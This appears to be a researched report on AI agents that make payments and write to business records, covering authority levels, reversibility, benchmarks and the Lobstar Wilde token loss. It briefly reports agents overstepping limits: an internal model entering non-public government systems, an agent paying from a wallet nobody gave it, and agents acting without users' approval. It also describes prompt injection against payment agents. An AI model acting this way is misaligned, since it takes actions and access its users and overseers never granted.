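# AI agents that make payments, schedule people and order work: how their errors cause harm

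## What operational agents are and what authority they hold

An operational agent is software that chooses and carries out actions in working systems, such as paying a bill, booking an appointment or ranking a case, without a person performing each step. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) chooses the actions and calls other software to carry them out. Operational agents affect people who never use them, because the agents write to systems of record, the databases an organisation treats as the truth about a balance, booking, debt or case. A clerk who later looks up a customer sees what the agent wrote and usually has no reason to doubt it.

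The word "agent" has no settled meaning, as Stackpole acknowledges in *Agentic AI, explained*, an overview from the MIT Sloan School of Management. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. That definition includes a program that only runs code in a test folder, so studying harm to third parties requires a narrower one.

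### One invoice, three systems

In an invented case, a printing firm ordered 100 boxes of paper at €82 each. The supplier's invoice for €8,200 was due on 30 October. It is now 12 November and nobody has paid.

An advisory tool reports that an invoice is thirteen days late and recommends paying it. An employee then decides whether to pay. Bad advice can mislead the employee, but the tool cannot move money itself.

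A fixed-rule program pays each invoice on its due date if the order, invoice and delivery note match. It moves money without anyone's help, but a programmer made all its decisions when writing the rule. In this case only 95 boxes arrived, so the documents did not match and the program stopped.

A language-model agent gets a goal, such as clearing overdue invoices, and a set of tools. It works out the steps as it goes instead of following a sequence that a programmer wrote in advance. It might find the delivery note for an order, notice that five boxes are missing, search the mailbox for a credit note and pay the reduced sum. It might instead write to the supplier or pay the full amount.

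An operational agent both chooses and acts, whereas an advisory tool only chooses and a fixed-rule program only acts. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, draws similar lines for finance. Its "autonomous financial agent" holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks. The survey excludes "co-pilot" tools that wait for a person's confirmation. That exclusion is too strict for a study of errors, because software that finds the supplier, works out the sum and fills in the form has already made nearly all the choices, and the person who clicks "approve" may see only what it prepared.

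The agent works in a cycle. The software around the model first fetches the invoice, the order, the delivery note and the supplier's bank details, and gives them to the model as text. The model then picks the next action and expresses it as a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and supplies its details, such as the supplier to pay, the amount of €7,790 and the account to pay from. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the call by checking that the agent has permission to make it and passing it to the bank. The accounting system then marks the invoice as paid and lowers the cash balance. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle starts again, perhaps with an email to the supplier about the missing boxes.

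An error can enter at any of these points. The bank details may be out of date, in which case the model's reasoning is sound but its data is wrong. The model may misread the delivery note, or read it correctly and put the wrong figure in the call. The accounting system may show the invoice as paid although the bank rejected the transfer. Once the entry is recorded, these errors all look the same to anyone who opens the file, and nobody can correct the entry until someone suspects it is wrong. Meanwhile, the entry reads "paid", the reminder program stops sending reminders, and the cash forecast uses the new balance.

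### Suggest, stage, act alone

An agent's authority, meaning what it may do with its choices, is separate from how well it chooses. An organisation can give the same model any of three levels of authority.

At the lowest level, the agent suggests a payment and an employee makes it. At the next level, the agent stages the payment, preparing it in full, but it takes effect only when a person approves it. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) describes a consumer version of this, OpenAI's personal agent Dots. When the price of a television drops by $300 some weeks after the user bought it, Dots notices, reads the shop's price-matching policy and drafts a refund claim, but sends the claim only once the user agrees. At the highest level, the agent acts alone, and people look at the result afterwards, if at all.

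That last level covers a wide range of authority. Mao and colleagues use a four-step scale. At Level 0 the agent gives advice. At Level 1 it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits and people approve the exceptions, so this level mixes staging with acting alone. At Level 2 it handles many types of transaction under a policy, and people review its work periodically. At Level 3 people set only goals and constraints.

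A single agent can also have different authority for different actions. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch statement for its personal agent, says that users decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, and that Muse checks with them before a purchase. The settings in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from asking every time to allowing all supported actions. A payment agent may carry a mandate, a signed record of what its user has authorised and within what limits. Users can misjudge what they have granted. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that Muse accepted a $600 offer for the reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address; Robb had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt and thought Muse would still ask about offers.

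Some systems appear only to make suggestions, but in practice they act. Software that sorts a hospital's referral letters by urgency makes no diagnosis, and a doctor still reads every letter, but the ranking determines how long each patient waits for that reading. The doctor reads the letters at the top of the list today and those at the bottom in three weeks.

### What can be undone

A reversible action has an exact inverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on language-model agents, writes this condition as exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, meaning that carrying out action *a* and then its inverse leaves the outside world as it was before. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action can produce an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no such remedy, or only an impractical one. The scheme follows 1987 database research by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth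 Salem, who described "sagas", long transactions in which each step has a compensating step.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary screens, classifies clearing a draft text field, for example, as reversible and a mistaken notification as compensable by a cancellation message. It classifies deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement as irreversible.

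Whether a payment can be compensated depends on what the recipient does, which the agent cannot know in advance. In the settlement example, the printing firm's €410 overpayment seems compensable if the supplier sends the money back, but not if the same tool call sends it to a stranger who empties the account. It is therefore safer to class a completed payment as irreversible and to treat any refund as compensation for its cost.

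Exact reversal is rarer than an "undo" button suggests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can already restore it without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may meet only the first requirement. Restoring an old state can also destroy newer work. In one of their database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look untouched but erased a row that had arrived in the meantime. They add that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation comes. A worker whose wages arrive a month late may already have missed a rent payment.

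Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can call, using their own five-class scale. About 62% fell into the lowest class, for read-only tools, and 115 of the other 203 fell into the most severe class. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, about half of the new ratings matched the draft and nearly all the rest were more severe.

### Counting mistakes

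Systems that flag or rank cases make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referral letters, of which 50 are truly urgent, and a program flags 80 letters, 40 of them correctly. The other 40 flagged letters are false positives, and those patients take up appointments that urgent patients could have used. The 10 urgent letters the program missed are false negatives, and those patients wait in the ordinary queue.

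Precision is the share of flagged cases that were truly urgent, which here is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of truly urgent cases that the program flagged, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the program misjudged 50 letters in 1,000, making it 95% accurate, and a program that never flagged anything would be just as accurate. If the hospital makes the program flag more readily, recall generally rises and precision falls. Recall is harder to measure in practice, since someone has to check the 920 letters that the program did not flag.

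An agent that pays invoices all year has to get the same job right repeatedly. Pass^k measures this as the share of tasks that a system completes correctly on all *k* attempts. If an agent handles any given invoice correctly 90% of the time and fails at random, its pass^4 is 0.9^4, or about 66%, and its pass^8 is about 43%. If a second agent always handles nine kinds of invoice correctly and always fails on a tenth, it also averages 90% on a test with equal numbers of each kind, but its pass^4 and pass^8 stay at 90%.

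The second agent is much easier to manage, because once the firm finds the kind of invoice it gets wrong, it can give that kind back to a person. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as passed if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Over four attempts, it would put the first agent ahead, at 99.99% against 90%. That is reasonable for a program that drafts answers for someone to pick from, but not for a payment agent, whose failed attempts can't simply be discarded.

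### Who uses such agents in late 2026

The clearest figures are for consumer agents, because their makers announce them. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents for which the user sets a goal, connects apps and defines what they can do on their own. The user must still approve every payment. At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could create one. On 2 December the company extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to subscribers in Europe, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to OpenAI figures reported by Infobae. Those totals indicate how many people Dots might reach, not how many use one.

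Meta launched Muse in early September. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). About a quarter of users open it daily and slightly more than a quarter have shopped with it, according to company figures in Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. The average purchase is about $200. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that Meta plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions Muse brings them. Meta will therefore earn more as Muse completes more purchases.

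The best measurement of agents' office work is probably Anthropic's, which covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made to its models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. According to the software vendor Cosmic, which relayed Anthropic's breakdown, back-office automation accounted for 9.1% and finance and accounting for 4.0%. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

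The 0.8% is a share of individual calls, about 8,000 in the sample, so it can understate how many tasks include an irreversible action. An agent that looks up ten records and then makes one payment produces ten harmless calls for each irreversible one, even though every task ends with money leaving an account. The figure also depends on Claude's classification of the calls, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its data were real or simulated.

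Elsewhere, public sources more often describe projects than give counts. Stackpole reports that JPMorgan Chase is exploring agents for fraud detection and loan approvals, and that Walmart is building them for customer service and merchandise planning. The Atlanta Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, wrote in December 2025 that a payment agent can choose which payment network to use and start the transfer itself.

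Judging by the case Stackpole describes, hospitals are at an earlier stage. The agent in that case searches clinical notes for adverse events among cancer patients. The researchers found that 80% of the work went into data engineering, governance, getting the people involved to agree, and fitting the agent into existing workflows. The well-documented systems at benefit agencies are older ones that apply fixed rules.

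Surveys are of limited help in measuring how widely AI agents are used. In a spring 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, 35% of respondents said they had adopted AI agents by 2023. Language-model agents had barely reached the market by then, so many of them probably had other kinds of automation in mind.

### Why simpler systems count as evidence

Many of the systems with the best-documented harms are far simpler than Dots or Muse. Some are classifiers, which score cases or sort them into groups such as "urgent" and "routine". Others apply a formula. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged benefit recipients' incomes to raise debts against them.

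Older systems that use formulas are still evidence about operational agents, because both act on people through the same records. Someone who receives a demand for money has the same difficulty getting an official to check the database entry behind it, whether a formula or a language model produced that entry. Courts, auditors and commissions of inquiry have also had years to examine the older systems, with powers to obtain documents and question witnesses. Few language-model agents have been examined this way.

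The older cases can't be used to estimate how often language-model agents make errors or how those errors are spread across files. A faulty formula makes the same error for everyone in the same position, so investigators who find one wrong debt can work out who else has one. A language-model agent may handle two identical files differently, which makes its mistakes scattered and harder to trace.

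A language-model agent can also fail in ways that a formula cannot. Text in an email or on a web page can redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. It can also try a workaround when the obvious method fails. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an internal model had trouble finding some public statistics and went into non-public parts of an Australian government service. The older cases also don't show what a language-model agent might get right. An agent that read a claimant's actual payslips could catch an error that a formula based on averages was bound to make.

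## Paying the right person the right amount

Before money leaves an account, a person or agent has to interpret the request, find the payee, work out the amount, check that the payer has authorised it, present a credential such as a password or card number, and send the payment. A clerk who pays an invoice does most of these steps personally and may notice when the result looks odd. An agent can make a mistake at any step. The later checks mostly establish whether the agent is allowed to pay, so they rarely catch a permitted payment to the wrong supplier.

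### From request to transfer

A user's request can leave out details that the agent needs to make the right payment. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard that Google created for purchases by agents. One sample request in its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Most people would take $1,000 as the total for both, but it is less clear whether that includes booking fees, or whether the agent should buy a single ticket if only one remains. The agent has to settle these points before it can fill in a payment. If it gets them wrong, the user can end up with the wrong tickets even if every later step works.

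Companies keep several records of the same supplier, which makes the right payee harder to find. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), which presents a test for finance agents, reports that a subcontractor in US construction finance may have four ID numbers and three spellings of its name across a company's systems. An agent that searches by name can therefore pick the wrong firm. Suppose the printing firm in the invoice example has records for both "Hill Paper" and "Hill Papers". If the agent picks the wrong one, the bank may well make the transfer, because the account exists. The printing firm finds out when the real supplier asks about the missing payment.

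Calculating the amount is simple arithmetic, but the inputs may be wrong. An agent that misses the printing firm's delivery note pays for 100 boxes instead of 95. Mistakes with units are larger. Payment software often stores money as a whole number of cents, so the correct €7,790 becomes 779000. A program that reads that number as euros pays a hundred times too much.

AP2's documentation is slightly inconsistent about units. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, and one example writes $200 as 20000, but another gives a maximum of 100.50, which in cents is about one dollar. That error would only block purchases. The documentation gives the currency of the total budget but doesn't specify whether the number is in dollars or cents. If one company's software wrote the budget in cents and another's read it as dollars, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

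Next, software checks the proposed payment against rules the payer has set, such as a spending limit, a list of approved suppliers or a signed mandate. This check would probably catch a payment of €779,000, but it wouldn't catch €7,790 going to Hill Papers if both firms are on the approved list.

The credential an agent pays with determines how much damage a wrong payment can do. A token for one purchase from one shop is useless elsewhere, but a bank password may give the agent access to the whole account. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI has reported that an agent paid fees on a test network from a wallet nobody had given it.

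The agent then sends the payment and waits for confirmation. If the confirmation goes missing, an agent that tries again may pay twice.

### Agents with a customer's password

Some bank customers have already given AI agents their username and password, the broadest credential they have. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October report for the news site Axios, said that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. The report relied largely on unnamed sources. Usually the customer had shared their login with the agent. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so the agent's visit broke their rules even when the customer wanted it.

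Bank executives worried most about what an agent might do once inside, especially if the customer had also let it make purchases or move funds. Some banks had tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart or determine whether a customer had authorised one.

That difficulty comes from the credential. A password shows only that whoever entered it knew it, not what the customer asked for, which payees were acceptable or how much the agent could spend.

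David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought the story conflated customers' use of agents with a cyberattack. In a post that appears in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, he wrote that most of the activity seemed to be customers sharing credentials with agents such as Meta's Muse so the agents could act for them. He added that this might break a bank's terms but was in no way an attack.

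Mills likewise told CBS News that the agents had not hacked or drained accounts and were largely following their users' instructions. Mills also said there was evidence of agents acting without their users' approval, such as one calling a bank with a complaint without first asking the account holder. So Sacks and Mills differ mainly over how worrying this is. "Unauthorised" can mean without the bank's permission or without the customer's, and in most of the reported cases the agents seem to have lacked only the bank's.

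Mills had heard from sources that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and told CBS that it had seen no unauthorised agent activity at all. The denial is consistent with Mills's report, because a bank can block agents as a precaution without having caught one. Neither report gives the number of agent logins or describes a customer who lost money, so they show that the practice exists, but not how common or costly it is.

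JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting agents' access anyway. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see transactions but not make them, much like a budgeting app. Sacks suggested the same compromise, and called full access with a customer's credentials "a different risk category". If a customer and bank later disagree over who bears a loss, it may also matter that the customer shared a password.

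### What an AP2 mandate permits

An agent with read-only access can't make payments, and mandates are meant to let it pay without giving it access to the whole account. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and donated it on 28 April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards, as PYMNTS reported. On the same day, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

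*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant supplies them, and its payment processor handles the payment. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a token for the purchase. The user reads and approves the mandate on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary fixed code without a language model. One company may fill several of these roles.

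The designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor therefore have to check the agent's work with fixed code.

Users sign two mandates. The checkout mandate sets out what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate sets out how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each begins "open", as a set of limits, and becomes "closed" when the agent attaches a particular order to it.

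The documentation's example is a pair of limited-edition gold trainers. With the user away, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of these trainers, from one named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour.
2. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user, who confirms them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
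3. The shop signs an order for the trainers at $199. The agent then signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the order, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes it.
4. The credential provider checks the shop and the price against the payment mandate and issues a token.
5. The shop checks the goods against the checkout mandate and starts the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order, takes the payment and issues a signed receipt.

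When the user is present, they see the finished order and sign the closed mandates directly.

If the price rises to $210, the credential provider refuses the payment. If hidden text on a web page sends the agent to a different shop, the payment fails because that shop isn't in the mandate. The same hidden text could lead an agent with a bank password to send money to a stranger, and only the bank's own checks could stop it. Users can also limit a mandate to certain dates, a number of repeat payments or a total budget.

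Mandates also leave better evidence. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that people handling a dispute need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the payment stayed within those bounds. With AP2 they can compare the signed limits with the signed order, whereas with a shared password the bank has the record of a valid login.

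But a mandate doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well. The agent drafts the limits, so if it misunderstands the request, the user has to notice the mistake on the confirmation screen. If someone who wanted size 8 approves size 9, the signed mandate will show that they wanted size 9. AP2's documentation says only that the limits cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. The initial version also focused on card payments and left instant bank transfers for later, so a user who wants an agent to pay the rent from a bank account may still have no way to give it more limited access than a password does.

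A valid mandate can also be used in the wrong place, for example after leaking into a debugging log. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this at eBay. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the redirected or repeated mandates. Adding two checks, one that ties each mandate to its task, agent and merchant and one that accepts each mandate only once, stopped every attack in the simulation. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

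The zero is probably too harsh for the current version of AP2, 0.2, which requires merchants and processors to match each mandate to a particular order. AP2 is still weaker against reuse, because it makes the shopping agent, the least trusted participant, responsible for not closing the same open mandate twice. Credential providers and processors may refuse a second order, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

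### How Lobstar Wilde gave away 52 million tokens

Spending limits matter most when the agent is wrong about what is in the account. Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency agent belonging to OpenAI employee Nik Pash, made this mistake in February 2026. Pash described what happened in a post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, a social-media account and freedom to do what it liked. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

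Then the session crashed. A tool name longer than 200 characters had got into the conversation history, and the language model's provider rejected every request that contained it. Pash could not repair the session and started a new one.

The agent ran on software called OpenClaw, which keeps some knowledge in files and some only in the running conversation. Before OpenClaw condenses a conversation that has grown too long, it prompts the agent to save anything important to a file. The crash bypassed that step. The agent's personality and list of tools survived because they were in files. But the agent had never saved the fact that its wallet already held tens of millions of tokens, so that information was lost.

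Pash told the new session to catch up by reading the old conversations. The agent learned from them that it had been giving tokens away, but not how many it already held. A user then claimed his uncle had tetanus and asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent bought about $300 of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It found 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them.

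The agent should have subtracted the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. At the time, $300 would have bought roughly 60,000 tokens.

Press reports pointed to a different mistake. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that an error caused the agent to send 1,000 times as many tokens as intended. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* relayed one user's guess that the agent had mistaken millions for thousands when reading another program's response.

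The size of the transfer doesn't show which explanation is right. A thousandth of 52 million tokens is 52,000, which were worth about $250, close to what the agent meant to give. That fits a decimal error, but the wrong amount would then have matched the entire contents of the wallet by coincidence. The account by pashpashpash is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent everything and because Pash had access to the agent's records, though it is still one man's account of his own agent.

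Other accounts of the transfer are weaker evidence. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes it to a misread request. According to ForkLog, the agent posted that it had tried to send four dollars, although the man had asked for 4 SOL. An agent's explanation of a payment cannot replace the transaction log.

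The size of the loss depends on the price. The tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them. As the story spread, their value rose to about $442,000, according to ITC.ua, or $450,000, according to Pash. The recipient sold them all in about 15 minutes for only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens and the selling pushed the price down.

The $450,000 is therefore a paper figure, since nobody could have sold 52 million tokens at that price. The $40,000 is a better guide to what a quick sale could have raised, though a patient seller might have got more. Pash did not end up poorer, but a firm that pays the wrong supplier can't count on the same outcome. Trades in the token paid fees into the agent's wallet, the publicity brought more trading, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000.

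A limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment even though the agent had forgotten the balance. Nothing in Pash's account of the incident suggests the agent had such a limit, and ITC.ua quotes him advising other developers not to put restrictive guardrails on their agents.

### The same task five times

CFAgentBench can show how often agents get financial work wrong better than a single incident can. Srivastava built simulated versions of 35 programs that a US construction firm's finance staff might use, including accounting systems, bank portals, payroll and email, and filled them with the books of one invented company. Srivastava imitated the trade's untidy records by giving the same supplier several identities and making some of the systems conflict.

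For each task, the agent gets an instruction and the programs' own tools. The test compares the records before and after the agent's work, so a plausible explanation isn't enough to pass. The agent must make the expected changes and no forbidden ones, such as adding an entry nobody asked for.

Srivastava wrote specifications for 1,014 tasks but reports the main results for 40. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted each task five times. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the pass^5, which is the share of tasks that a model got right on all five attempts.

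| Model | All 40 tasks: one attempt | All 40 tasks: all five | Six invoice tasks: one attempt | Six invoice tasks: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest success rate on a single attempt, 0.67, but its score fell the most when a task counted only if all five attempts succeeded (pass^5). If every attempt at every task had been equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, its pass^5 would have been 0.67^5, or about 0.14. It was actually 0.38, because some tasks were reliably easy. All three models got all six payroll checks right every time.

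The invoice tasks involved assigning an invoice to the right cost category and holding back payments because of subcontractors' insurance certificates. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 43% of its attempts at these tasks but didn't get any task right all five times, so one good result would have given a manager little reason to expect another. Each payment hold would take a person less than five minutes, but the two Qwen models never got one right.

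Srivastava ran the models with deliberate randomness turned off, and attributes the remaining variation to the shared servers that ran them. Small differences in how such servers group requests and round numbers can change a tool call. At a company that uses a similar service, an agent could handle an invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, even if the invoice and the instructions were the same.

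The software connecting agents to their tools also affected scores. In an early version of the test, agents had to reach every tool through one general command. One model adapted to this, but another kept calling the tools by their real names and scored near zero. The problem disappeared when Srivastava made each tool available under its own name. Some of a model's apparent incompetence with payments may therefore come from a fault in how it was connected to the accounts.

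No model executed a forbidden payment, but this is limited evidence of restraint because the agents had instructions never to move money and the simulated payment tools could only stage a transfer. The test can't show what the same agents would do with a live bank connection.

With only 40 tasks, each overall score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the three models means little. Two of the eight areas of work had only one task each. Srivastava also works in the industry, at Beiing Human, whose customers' emails supplied some of the task ideas.

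The test also does not cover the strongest models. Srivastava had not tested a leading closed model when the paper appeared in June 2026, and says one might pass easily, fail in the same way or fail differently. Srivastava estimates that running all 40 tasks five times on Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $57.

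## Acting before a payment is final

An agent can pick the right payee and amount and still cause a loss by acting too early. A card payment happens in stages. The customer's bank first authorises it, which reserves the money. The shop's payment processor then submits a capture, a request to collect that money, which later settles or fails. The payment is final once either has happened. Until then the outcome is undecided, so nobody can look it up.

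If an agent ships the goods before the payment is final, the shop may never get paid. If it charges the customer again, the shop may collect twice. If it waits, the order may miss its delivery date.

### Why four records disagree

An online shop might track a payment in its own copy of the processor's records, its accounting ledger, its order system and a feed from its bank. These systems learn of changes through messages. For example, Stripe, a large payment processor, explains in *How events work* that each relevant change in an account produces an "event", which Stripe can send to the shop's software.

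Messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* says that if a shop's server is down, the processor keeps retrying for up to three days, so messages may come late. It also advises shops to guard against processing an event twice and warns that, in rare cases, Stripe fails to generate the event at all. The commerce platform Fourthwall warns in *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices* that news of a change to an order can arrive before news that the order exists. Fourthwall also doesn't guarantee delivery, and recommends fetching the data periodically to catch what is missing. The processor Checkout.com, in *Are webhooks delivered in chronological order?*, tells shops to sort messages by the time written inside each one, not by the order in which they arrive.

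The same fault also looks different in each system. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), a simulated test of how agents handle unsettled payments, models what happens when the message "settled" arrives twice. The copy of the processor's records keeps one status per payment and the order system keeps one per order, so the repeat changes nothing and both look normal. The ledger adds a line for every message, so the income appears twice. The bank feed shows two lines, with nothing to indicate that they are the same money. All four systems are working as designed, and an agent that reads only one of them can't tell that the message came twice.

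### One order with a lost message

In an example from Sharma, the message that goes missing is the one announcing that the customer's money has arrived.

| Second | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | The processor submits the capture. |
| 120 | The agent gets the case. It has until second 600 to ship. |
| 121 | The copy of the processor's records shows "submitted" and the order system shows "placed". The ledger has an entry for the submitted capture. |
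| 300 | The capture settles, but the messages to the processor copy and the order system get lost. |
| 360 | The bank feed shows the money in its next batch. |

The agent can also query the true outcome instead of reading the shop's copies. This query returns "unknown" at second 121 and "settled" from second 300. An agent that waits and checks again can ship with almost five minutes to spare.

An agent that reads only the processor copy may conclude that the payment never went through and submit the capture again. Whether the customer then pays twice depends on the idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request. Suppose the order costs $1,000 and the original capture had the key "order-1042". If the agent sends the same key again, the processor recognises the request and collects $1,000 once. If the agent makes up the key "order-1042-b", the processor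 treats the request as a new purchase. The original capture still settles at second 300 and the new one settles too, so the customer pays $2,000, even though the two retries look identical to the agent when it makes them.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payment processor saves the result of the first request made with a given key, returns that result for any repeat, and rejects a repeat with different details, such as a new amount. In the older version of Stripe's interface, the saved result can be an error message. An agent that keeps getting the same error might then try a new key, which risks a second charge.

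Agents seem to rarely make up a new key when they resend a request. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. In the runs where every service accepted keys, agents resent 490 requests while the original was still on its way. They reused the original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. In two cases they made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused a duplicate. The more common mistake was sending the first request without a key, which happened 56 times, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate.

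### Scoring the money, not the answer

Sharma's benchmark has 321 tasks, each about one order with a pending capture. Software keeps a hidden log of what really happened and updates the shop's four systems from it through unreliable messages. The agent can read those systems, run the direct check, wait, retry the capture, ship, refund, write off the debt, close the case or pass it to a human analyst. In CFAgentBench, agents were never allowed to move money, but here a shipment that would be a gamble at second 121 can be right at second 300.

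The score is the merchant's final position:

cash − cost of goods − liability − dispute fee − escalation fee

Liability is any money the shop holds beyond the value of the goods the customer received. Sharma sets the cost of goods at 60% of the price, the dispute fee at $25 and the fee for involving an analyst at $18. For a $1,000 order, the formula gives these results:

| Outcome | Cash | Deductions | Final position |
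|---|---|---|---|
| Capture settles, shop ships | $1,000 | $600 goods | $400 |
| Capture settles, shop keeps the money but never ships | $1,000 | $1,000 liability, $25 dispute | −$25 |
| Shop charges twice and ships | $2,000 | $600 goods, $1,000 liability, $25 dispute | $375 |
| Capture fails, shop has not shipped | $0 | none | $0 |
| Capture fails, shop has shipped | $0 | $600 goods | −$600 |

By this measure, a double charge costs the shop only $25, although the customer is $1,000 short until the shop refunds the money. The benchmark therefore measures harm to merchants much better than harm to customers.

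An agent's loss on a task is the gap between its final position and that of a reference program that is given the time and outcome of the capture in advance. The program has no information about later surprises such as a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back.

### Why early shipping looks good

Ninety of the tasks form 45 pairs. When the agent receives them, the two tasks in a pair have the same four records except for the order identifiers, and the direct check returns "unknown" for both. One capture will later settle and the other will fail permanently, so the shop should ship only one of the two orders. The best first move in both tasks may be to wait.

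One simple program that Sharma tested ships as soon as the ledger shows an entry for the payment. That entry appears when the processor submits the capture, long before anyone knows whether it will settle. The program still gets 65.7% of single tasks exactly right, second only to the rule that waits for finality, because most captures in the benchmark settle.

The pairs remove that advantage by giving each outcome equal weight. The early shipper loses an average of $113.07 on orders whose captures settle and $393.99 on orders whose captures fail. Its overall average loss of $253.53 is the largest of any program, about a dollar more than the loss from choosing actions at random.

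| Program | Exactly right, single run | Right on all five runs | Average loss, all tasks | Average loss, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for confirmed finality | 85.4% | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |
| Ships at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | 32.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| ReAct loop | 54.0% | 17.4% | $128.19 | $116.97 |
| Follows the majority of the four records | 33.5% | 16.2% | $229.06 | $171.02 |

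The ReAct loop is named after a common design for language-model agents that alternates between observing and acting. Sharma's version uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It decides from the shop's own records, so it is right when the message it needs happens to arrive. Across five runs of the same task, with different messages lost each time, its score falls from 54.0% to 17.4%. A variant that checks the records again before any irreversible action does no better, because an outdated record usually shows the same thing the second time. Lost messages do the most damage overall, while changes in message order never affect any program's decision.

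The waiting rule ships or refunds only after the direct check returns a final status, and it reuses the original key for retries. Its score stays at 85.4% because the simulated faults never affect the direct check, as Sharma acknowledges. The result shows how useful a reliable status check is, but not how well an agent could weigh conflicting records if that check were slow or missing. The rule's lead over the ReAct loop on the pairs is also small, at about $13.

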